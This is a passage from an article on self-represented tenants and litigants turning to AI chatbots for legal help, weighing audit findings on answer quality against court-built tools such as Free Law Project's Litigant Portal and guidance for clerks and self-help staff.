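People who can't get a lawyer weigh all these risks differently. There is generally no right to an attorney in civil matters such as evictions and orders of protection, and Ambarian (2026), in *New program to train "community justice workers" to help Montanans*, reports that finding one can be difficult and expensive. Hicks says this is a common reason why people who represent themselves turn to AI.

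For people without a lawyer, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot are a search engine, a friend's advice or a guess. Porcaro argues that courts should judge a chatbot against the other kinds of help the courts could offer. By that standard, a tool could be much worse than a lawyer and still be worth having. In the Nevada audit, helpful answers outnumbered harmful ones by about 46 to 1.

That ratio isn't enough to decide the matter, because the harm from one missed hearing can outweigh the benefit of many saved trips to the courthouse. A confident wrong answer can also be worse than none, because a tenant who would have called the clerk's office about a deadline may not call once she has read that she has 30 days.

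Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is working with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota to build a more controlled kind of help. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes its Litigant Portal, which takes people through specific legal situations and helps them prepare court forms. They can follow a series of buttons or ask an AI assistant that uses the same court-provided content. The buttons lead to a limited number of outcomes, so court staff could check all of them in advance. Staff can't check every answer the assistant might give, but it can answer questions in the user's own words.

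Frank describes the sort of person these tools have to serve, someone who arrives with the wrong form, a nearly dead phone and a hearing in twenty minutes. That person seems unlikely to open the links under an answer to check it.

Some court officials have therefore focused on the people who help litigants. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) describes a group that found it hard to give the public examples of safe AI use without seeming to endorse a tool. The same use could also be low or high risk depending on the context. The group decided to write guidance for clerks, librarians and self-help center workers instead. These staff can ask a tenant when she received the notice and whether she has a housing voucher, but people searching from home outside working hours don't have that help.
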